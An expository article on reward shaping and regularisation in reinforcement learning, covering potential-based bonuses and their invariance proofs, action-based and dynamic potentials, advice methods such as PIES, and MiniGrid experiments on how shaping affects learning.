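# Building a designer's preferences into a learning system through reward shaping and regularisation

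## Rewards, penalties and what a designer wants from a learner

Reward shaping and regularisation are two ways of influencing what a machine-learning system learns to do. Both belong mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In reward shaping, a designer adds terms to that reward. In regularisation, the designer adds to the training objective a penalty based on properties of the system's decision rule, such as how random it is or how far it has moved from an earlier version. Engineers use these methods on robots, game-playing programs and language models, sometimes to help the system reach a goal sooner and sometimes to make it behave differently, accepting a worse score on the original task.

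### How a reinforcement learner works

The learner (usually called the "agent") interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives the state, which is a description of the situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns the next state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule, usually probabilistic, for picking an action in each state.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to the charger. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. One possible policy is to search whenever the charge is high and, when it is low,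 to recharge nine times in ten and search the rest of the time.

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, since a search that finds a can may also drain the battery. The learner's target is therefore the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

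With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 to a learner that reaches it in 15 steps and about 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the quicker path scores higher. Murphy (2025) gives this example in *Reinforcement Learning* and treats the discount factor, like the reward function, as a choice that has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants. A designer who sets γ below 1 already favours speed before adding anything to the reward.

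For a given policy, V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q is therefore more useful for comparing actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and there may be more than one. A learner that has the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

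Some algorithms estimate Q-values from experience and use them to choose actions. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. They run the policy, record the returns, and change its parameters slightly so that actions with high returns become more probable and actions with low returns less probable. Repeating this many times raises the expected return, though the policy may reach only a local optimum.

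### Measuring randomness and distance

A penalty on a policy needs some number to act on. Entropy measures randomness:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.33, and a policy that always picks the same action has entropy zero. Murphy reports that practitioners commonly add an entropy bonus to the training objective so that the policy stays somewhat random.

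KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another. In most of the work on regularisation, the comparison is between the learner's policy π and a fixed reference policy:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

Suppose the reference gives two options probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the learner always takes the less likely one. The KL divergence is then log(1 ÷ ¼) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, a figure *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) uses in a worked example. If the two distributions match, the divergence is zero. The measure is asymmetric. Swapping the roles, so that the reference never takes the first option and the learner takes it three times in four, makes the divergence infinite. A KL penalty therefore rules out any option to which the reference gives zero probability.

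When the reference distribution is uniform over m actions, the KL divergence equals log m minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy is the same, up to a constant, as penalising divergence from uniform choice. But the formula alone does not determine a penalty's effect. Wu and colleagues apply the divergence penalty to the outcomes of actions rather than to the actions, and they caution that objectives using the same divergence need not be equivalent.

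### Hints and preferences

A hint is an addition meant to speed up learning of the original task without changing which behaviour is best. A preference is something the designer wants from the behaviour itself, even if that means getting less of the original reward.

Sutton and Barto give an example of each. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, they suggest a reward of 1 per object and a small negative reward for jerky motion. Smoothness is a preference here because the designer wants it and may accept a slightly slower arm to get it. For chess, they warn against rewarding the capture of pieces. Such a reward is meant as a hint, since captures usually help to win, but a learner might find ways to take pieces while losing the game. They say the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

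The added term alone is often not enough to tell whether it is a hint or a preference. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving, and one of the rewards they found penalises changing lanes. As a hint towards safe driving, this penalty can fail badly, because it discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. But if the passengers hate weaving through traffic and would rather arrive late, the same penalty works as intended when it keeps the car behind a slow lorry that it could have overtaken.

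Potential-based shaping adds bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged. This makes it ideal for a hint but useless for a preference, since a learner that finishes learning ends up with the behaviour that was best without the bonuses. Wu and colleagues, whose own penalty lacks this guarantee, likewise argue that whether one should want it depends on whether the addition is guidance or a further requirement of the task. The one easy case is when two policies earn the same task reward, because even a tiny preference can then choose between them without lowering that reward.

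Knox and colleagues offer a way to think about the difference between a shaping term and a part of the true objective. Suppose a car's designer cares about both fuel and collisions. If the weights are right, better optimisation may trade one against the other, but it will not make the overall result worse. With a shaping term it can, because the learner may collect more of the bonus while the outcome the designer cares about declines. The distinction depends heavily on the weights being right, and they concede that it blurs when nobody has written down the true objective.

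In practice, designers seldom state which parts of a reward are the goal and which are guidance. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. They examined eight of those closely, and none of the eight described this distinction. Only one discussed the harm shaping can do, in a racing task where the reward for staying near the centre of the track kept the cars off the best racing line. Knox and colleagues propose defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each.

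In Murphy's example of a misplaced hint, a soccer player that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A large part of the trouble is that the player can earn the bonus repeatedly. A bonus given once, at a milestone, cannot accumulate, although it can still change which course of action scores best. A bonus given at every step can let a learner score more by delaying the finish, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026).

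*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to three states. The learner spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. If the goal's reward is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer then tries to encourage progress by changing the intermediate reward from −1 to +1. Staying in the intermediate state now yields 1 per step, while continuing to the goal yields only about 0.21 per step. The learner therefore stays in the intermediate state, where the true reward is still −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment.

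Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing means and ends has this effect when the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. Their theorem covers only this small environment, but they expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat.

Adding a well-chosen preference to a reward does not make the reward complete. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to favour dirt paths. The reward expresses this correctly, but the designer never thought of lava, so the reward leaves it out and the robot drives straight through the lava. The robot was trained on a proxy reward, which only approximates what its designer wants.

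### Where a wish can enter training

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes reward design from other ways of improving a learner, such as better exploration or imitation, because reward design acts directly on the objective. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) describe how a learner derives a value function from the reward function, a policy from the values, and decisions from the policy, though some algorithms skip the values. A person's advice can enter at any of these stages, not just through the reward, and the survey calls the four options reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing. This use of "shaping" is broader than the traditional one, which referred mostly to extra rewards.

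Work by Knox and Stone, which the survey covers, shows how much the point of entry matters. They fit a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much reward a human trainer would give for an action, and then add the same quantity, with a weight β, in different places:

- **In the reward:** R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a). The learner sums this over future steps, so approval of one action also raises the value of whatever leads up to it.
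- **In the values:** Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a). Here the trainer's approval counts as a verdict on the action itself, consequences included. Knox and Stone found that human feedback suited this reading better.
- **In the policy:** the learner picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), while the stored Q-values stay as they were.

In these methods β decays over time, so the trainer's advice gradually loses influence over the learner. If the designer keeps β fixed, the same formulas can express a lasting preference.

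Advice can also affect only the learner's starting values. According to Knox and colleagues, Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about how to do a task in the initial values or the initial policy, not in the reward. A learner that starts with a high value for some action tends to try it early, and later experience can overwrite the estimate. Starting values therefore work well for hints, but a preference placed there is liable to be lost.

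Unlike all of these, a penalty in the objective depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to actions, and not only on what happens in the environment. The learner maximises expected return minus β times some function of its policy, such as the KL divergence from a reference policy. Two policies might by chance take identical actions for a whole day and still incur different penalties. Wu and colleagues instead put their KL term inside the reward, where any ordinary learning algorithm can use it unchanged.

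A constraint is a limit stated separately from the reward, and behaviour must respect it however much reward could be gained by breaking it. Some methods that go by that name do something weaker. Najar and Chetouani describe systems that accept rules of the form "in this situation, the value of this action is at least 1", or, in a later version, "prefer this action to that one". These rules restrict the learner's estimates and affect its behaviour only indirectly. Other algorithms limit how much the policy can change in a single update, but they don't restrict which policy the learner ends up with.

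Finally, a designer can intervene in the learner's choice of action. A trainer may limit the actions available at a given moment, or a robot may carry out a weighted blend of its own command and a supervisor's. In the simplest version, the intervention doesn't directly change anything inside the learner, which learns only from the results of the actions it was steered into.

### A robot with two routes

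An example with one decision is enough to compare these methods exactly. A delivery robot chooses between a short route, which gives a reward of 1.0, and a quiet route, which gives 0.8, and the episode then ends. Its designer prefers the quiet route.

There is only one state, so the policy is a single number, the probability of taking the quiet route. Each delivery is a single step, so discounting has no effect and the Q-values equal the two rewards. Without intervention, a learner that masters this task always takes the short route. If the designer truly prefers the quiet route, that outcome is a failure, and correcting it reduces task reward by 0.2 per delivery. If the designer suggested the quiet route only as a hint, mistakenly believing it would earn more reward, then training should end with the learner taking the short route.

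## Reward bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

If the designer of the delivery robot suggests the quiet route only as a hint, the bonus that carries the hint should not change which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of bonuses with this property. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to success. Whenever the learner moves from s to a next state s′, it receives the discounted change in potential on top of the ordinary reward:

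$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with and without this bonus. Subject to conditions on how large the potentials may grow and how episodes end, the designer can choose any potential function, sensible or not, without knowing how the environment works. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of 2025 lecture notes, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

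A year before the theorem appeared, Randløv and Alstrøm used a bonus that lacked this form to train a learner to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the learner gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. Without discounting, it can do this forever and collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

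If the designer gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step right still brings a bonus of 3, but a step left brings −3. Going back and forth then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without bonuses. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the basic idea for the undiscounted case as the requirement that the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. Potential works like altitude, since a walker who returns to the same spot has climbed as far as they have descended.

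### Adding up the bonuses

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over an episode. For an episode of three steps, the discounted total is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens at any length (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum). If G is the ordinary return of an episode with N steps, the return with bonuses is

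$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner can't influence the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials stay within fixed bounds. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, which preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns.

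With finitely many states the potentials are always bounded. If they are unbounded, the bonus can favour one policy over another. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the example of a learner that starts at zero on the number line and walks away from it forever, either left or right. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the potentials to the right of zero are 2, 6, 14 and so on, with zero everywhere else. Each step to the right earns a bonus of 1, and each step to the left earns nothing. The bonus has the required form but favours going right, because the potentials grow as fast as the discounting shrinks them.

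The cancellation also requires γ to be the learner's own discount factor. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave γ out and give a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A discounting learner then receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With γ = 0.99, a learner that stays in a state with a potential of 10 receives an extra 0.1 per step.

There is a second proof, which Klassen gives in full, that works through the Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of this equation and rearranging gives the same equation for the task with bonuses. Therefore

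$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The bonus lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. If the potential Φ(s) equals the optimal value V(s), then with the bonuses the best action in every state has a Q-value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. A learner could then tell good actions from bad ones without looking beyond the next step. A designer who knew the optimal values would have little need for training, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them. For a grid in which a move goes the intended way about 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Klassen describes using minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

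### Where an episode ends

Most training episodes end, which leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the sum of the bonuses. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows with a small example that this can change the best policy. A learner chooses between two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonus, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both. The learner therefore chooses the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though that state gives no reward.

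Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one state, because the potential of the second-to-last state then does not cancel. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. If the potentials rise towards the goal, the learner collects bonuses along the way, and a penalty on the final step cancels them.

The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts off, whatever state the learner is in at that point. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Ng and colleagues had dealt with goal states by restricting the bonuses for leaving them, but Grześ points out that a goal's potential matters earlier, when the learner enters the goal.

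The rule is still necessary with only one goal if the learner discounts. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the goal gives a reward of 1 but has a potential of −5. Arriving then lowers the return, so the learner does best by never arriving. In Klassen's row of states, the goal's potential of 9 is harmless only because the task has no discounting and every finished episode ends in the same place.

If the delivery robot's starting state has any potential c and the potential is zero where the episode ends, both routes receive the same bonus, γ × 0 − c = −c. The short route is worth 1.0 − c and the quiet route 0.8 − c, so the short route is still ahead by 0.2. Adding a stop along the quiet route wouldn't change this gap. If the robot passes through a park with a potential of 5, it gains 5γ on entering and loses 5 on leaving one step later. Discounted to the start, that loss is worth −5γ, so it cancels the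 gain.

A potential-based bonus can therefore give the learner a hint about the quiet route, but it can't make that route optimal if the task reward favours another. It also can't make one of two equally good routes better than the other. If both yielded 1.0, both would still be optimal with the bonus, although it might affect which one the learner settled on.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

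Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose the designer must choose a bonus F(s, a, s′) for every possible transition before knowing anything about the environment's dynamics or reward. If the bonus is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some reward function, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it (course notes, *Inverse RL*).

To leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, a bonus must have the same total along every path from a given state. Suppose instead that two paths from the same state bring total bonuses of 0.5 and 0.2. In some environment, the learner could have to choose between exactly these paths, and the one with the smaller bonus could bring 0.1 more task reward. The learner would then take the wrong path. Jenner and colleagues prove that, for discounted tasks that never end, only bonuses that come from bounded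 potentials have the same total along every path from a given state.

Designers usually know something about the dynamics. The original converse assumes that any state might follow any other, which is false of a robot in a building. Jenner and colleagues greatly weaken this assumption. They show that bounded potentials are still the only safe choice when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible, as long as there are two different actions that might lead to any two different states that could come next. For example, if a designer knows that the learner moves on a grid and can't jump across it, but doesn't know where the walls are, no other kind of bonus is safe.

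The converse allows other bonuses to be harmless in some tasks. If the designer of the delivery robot adds 0.1 to the quiet route, the bonus is not potential-based, but the short route still wins by 1.0 to 0.9. The designer can be sure of this only because they know the gap between the routes is 0.2. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. This is equivalent to adding a bonus that depends on the reward, whereas the converse concerns bonuses chosen without knowing the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But a designer who knows the task well enough to use these other changes may not need to give the system a hint.

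### The same effect from starting values

Sutton and Barto would put a hint into the learner's starting values instead of its reward. For potential-based bonuses, the two approaches turn out to be the same, at least for simple learners. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After each step, it updates the entry for the action it took:

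$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The error, in brackets, is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one.

Wiewiora compares two learners. The first receives the bonuses and starts from some table Q₀(s, a). The second receives no bonuses, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Both go through the same sequence of experiences. Suppose that so far each entry has changed by the same amount for both learners, which is true at the beginning because nothing has changed yet. If the first learner's current table is Q(s, a), the second learner's is then Q(s, a) + Φ(s), and its next error is

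$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum. The error then becomes

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) + \left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right]$$

This equals the first learner's error with the bonus included, so both learners make the same update. By induction, they do so at every later step.

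Suppose Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s′) = 5, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with no task reward and Q₀ equal to zero. The first learner receives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and raises its entry from 0 to 1.25. The second learner's entry starts at 2. Its error is also 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the entry rises to 3.25. The entries differ by 2, the potential of s, both before and after the update.

To act alike, the learners must also choose actions in a way that depends only on the differences between Q-values. Most common methods do this, including taking the action with the largest Q-value, with or without an occasional random choice, and softmax, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Learners that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values could act differently. With Q-values of 1 and 3, such a learner would pick the second action 75% of the time, but adding 10 to both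 would reduce this to about 54%.

If action choice depends only on the differences between action values, the two learners have the same action probabilities after the same experiences, so any training history is equally likely for both. The result extends to similar algorithms, including Sarsa, which updates using the next action the learner takes instead of the best one. In tasks that end, the equivalence also requires the final state to have a potential of zero, because these algorithms fix that state's value at zero.

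Wiewiora concludes that when the values are stored in a table, one might as well set the starting values and skip the bonuses. He leaves open whether the bonuses have an advantage when the states are continuous. It can be hard to give a neural network chosen starting values, so a bonus may be more convenient there.

The equivalence also helps explain why the hint's influence fades even though the bonuses continue throughout training. The bonuses in effect only set a first guess at the values, and Q-learning reaches the correct values from any first guess if it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably.

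### Potentials that depend on the action or the time

Advice is often about what to do in a state, and a potential that depends only on the state can't say this directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method in 2003 to potentials over states and actions:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The sum cancels as before, but now leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. The learned Q-values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the best action may not have the largest Q′. The learner therefore has to add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

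The signs are easy to get wrong. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) consider an expert who tries to encourage one action by giving it a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of zero. Ignoring discounting, taking the action then brings a bonus of −1 unless the same state and action recur on the next step. The two rows below show how the correction deals with this for the delivery robot. The short route has a potential of zero in both rows, so its Q-value is always 1.0.

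| Potential of the quiet route | Bonus for taking it | Its learned Q-value | After adding the potential back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the robot's Q-values start at zero and it adds the potential back, so it gives the quiet route a score of 0.5 and the short route 0. It tries the quiet route first and switches to the short one once it has learned the values, which is how a hint should work. In the second row, the bonus becomes a preference, because a robot that omits the correction compares 1.3 with 1.0 and settles on the quiet route permanently.

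A potential can also change during training, for instance if a program estimates it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the learner arrived there:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

The amount subtracted on departure then equals the amount added on arrival, even if the designer has revised the potential in between. The total is −Φ(s₀, t₀), again the same for every policy. The proof shows that the learner can settle before the potential does, contrary to what some researchers had thought. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with random potentials that never settled.

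The equivalence with starting values no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because a table filled in beforehand can't reflect those changes. If the potential of s′ has changed by d since the start, the first update involving s′ shifts the gap between the two learners' entries by αγd. The shift affects only the action they have just taken, so it can change which action looks best. For a single learner that goes on to find the optimal policy, the disagreement is temporary.

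When several learners share an environment, the guarantee is weaker, even for fixed potentials. The bonuses preserve the set of Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own policy. However, the bonuses can change which equilibrium the learners reach.

### Turning any reward into advice

It is often easier to say "reward moves to the right" than to find a potential function with that effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let an expert supply any reward function R† and still keep the guarantee. Their method learns a potential alongside the ordinary Q-values. It treats Φ(s, a) as the value of a second task whose reward is −R†, under the policy the learner is currently following. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

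$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\dagger}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s',a')\right]$$

Rearranging the terms shows that the expected bonus, γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a), is exactly R†(s, a). The learner thus receives the expert's reward on average, as a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the Q-values would be off only by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a). If Φ started at zero, the learner could then ignore the correction and pick the action with the largest Q-value.

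The converse of the original theorem gives a reason to doubt that the best policy stays unchanged. If the average bonus equals R†, the learner is in effect training on R + R†, which for most choices of R† changes the best policy in some environment. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues found the mistake. The bonuses from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time. The initial potential is therefore the right correction only for the first state and action of the run, and starting it at zero doesn't help later.

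Suppose the delivery robot's expert sets R† to 0.5 for the quiet route and zero for the short one. The potential of the quiet route starts at zero and falls towards −0.5, which gives the second row of the table. Without a correction, the robot settles on the quiet route, just as it would if the designer had added 0.5 to that route's reward.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem in a two-by-two grid, where the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner never found the best policy, even with more exploration. The original experiments, on a larger grid and on balancing a pole, had used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed this.

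Adding the current potential Φₜ when choosing actions restores the guarantee. But in the small grid, the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than a learner with no advice, because the correction uses the latest potential while the bonuses already built into the Q-values came from earlier ones. Suppose the robot takes the quiet route once, with a learning rate of 0.1 for Q and 0.5 for Φ. The route's potential was still zero, so the robot gets no bonus, and the route's Q-value rises from 0 to 0.08. Its potential then falls to −0.25. The corrected score of the quiet route is now −0.17, while the untried short route still scores zero, so following the advice once has made the robot favour the short route.

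Behboudian and colleagues therefore propose leaving the reward alone, in a method they call policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The learner estimates Q from the task reward only and learns Φ from −R† as before, but uses Φ only to choose actions. It picks the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no effect, and the learner converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions. This resembles the version of Knox and Stone's method that adds a trainer's advice in the policy, but Φ also takes into account the later consequences of following the advice. Once the delivery robot has learned both sets of values, the quiet route scores 0.8 + 0.5ξ and the short route scores 1.0. The robot takes the quiet route while ξ is above 0.4 and the short route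 afterwards.

PIES found the best policy in the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice helped it learn faster in all three tasks. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned how quickly ξ falls separately for good and bad advice. In the small grid, they got the best results by removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess how quickly to reduce ξ.

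## How such bonuses change the course of learning

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but a learner with limited training may never find that policy. As Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) point out in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, the guarantee covers where learning ends up if it converges, not how long that takes. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering the learner away from the useful parts of the environment. Their argument is theoretical, because they switched the bonus off in their own training runs.

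One reason is that the theorem compares expected returns, while a learner only has samples. Suppose the delivery robot currently takes each route half the time and uses a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts one parameter after each delivery. With the usual logistic formula for the probability, the adjustment is proportional to half the return. It goes up after the quiet route, making that route more likely, and down after the short one. A potential of c for the starting state lowers both returns by c:

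| Potential of the starting state | Adjustment after the quiet route | Adjustment after the short route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| −10 | +5.40 | −5.50 | −0.05 |

On average, the robot moves towards the short route equally fast in all three rows. With a potential of 0.9, every delivery moves it that way. With a potential of −10, the swings are about a hundred times larger than the average movement, so the average would only become visible over thousands of deliveries. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, in policy-gradient methods that use full returns, the bonus leaves the average update unchanged but can increase its variance.

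### What the learner sees at each step

Many practical algorithms don't use full returns. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. PPO evaluates an action using the rewards and the critic's estimates over the following steps, giving the nearest steps the most weight. Learning can therefore depend on how a bonus is spread over an episode as well as on its total.

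Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the bonus into two parts:

$$F(s,s') = \underbrace{\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{\text{progress}} + \underbrace{(\gamma-1)\,\Phi(s')}_{\text{per step}}$$

The progress part of the bonus is positive when the potential rises. The per-step part depends only on where the learner ends up, so the learner receives it even when standing still. In the experiments, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance from the start to the goal, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, a learner that never leaves the start receives a bonus of 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over an episode of 324 steps. One that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives only about 1.1 in total. Discounting reverses the order, making standing still worth 0.96 and reaching the goal worth 1. But PPO only estimates the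 discounted sum, so the guarantee doesn't determine how it will respond to these rewards.

Because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, the learner gets a positive bonus for stepping into lava. The bonus for that step from state s is 0 − Φ(s), and Φ(s) is negative. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, the step into lava brings a bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brings about 0.12. Over the whole episode, dying earns the same discounted total of bonuses as reaching the goal, but the learner collects them sooner. The task reward therefore still makes the goal the better choice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that the early bonus would increase deaths at the start of training, before the learner has found out how much reward the goal brings.

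### The MiniGrid experiments

They tested this and other predictions in 160 training runs, after preregistering their conditions, measures and statistical tests. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid environments. On a 9×9 grid, a line of wall or lava separates the learner from the goal, with a single gap whose position changes between episodes. The learner has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 area. It earns a task reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger if it arrives sooner.

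All runs used PPO for 3 million steps, and only the reward differed between conditions. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal. The other used the length of the shortest path around the obstacle, which a program computed from the full map. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. The table gives the success rate averaged over training, with the number of runs that never learned the task in brackets.

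| Obstacle and view | No bonus | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential outperformed both the straight-line potential and no bonus with either view. Its advantage over no bonus was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference. With the larger view, learners without a bonus soon stopped dying but often ran out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they had not crossed the lava line, which suggests that they struggled to find the gap. The shortest-path potential leads to the gap, while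 the straight-line potential may lead to the edge of the lava.

In the wall task with the larger view, learners did so well without a bonus that one could add little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning even though it satisfied the theorem, reducing the average success rate by 0.12 (p = 0.002). There was no evidence that bonuses help more when the learner sees less.

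The early deaths appeared as predicted. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, lava ended 22.5% of episodes when there was no bonus, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential next to lava, as a designer might to keep the learner away from it. This had no detectable effect on learning, and the early death rate was 56.3%. Under the zero-terminal rule, lowering the potential beside the lava increases the bonus for stepping into it.

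A further 20 runs, ten per task, used a bonus that did not come from a potential. It rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance but, as in the bicycle experiment, did not penalise moving away. None of the 20 runs learned the task. Their final policies moved in loops in almost every episode, and an episode that ran out of time brought bonuses of 11.0 to 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the straight-line potential. Both bonuses used the same distances, so the failure came from the form of the bonus.

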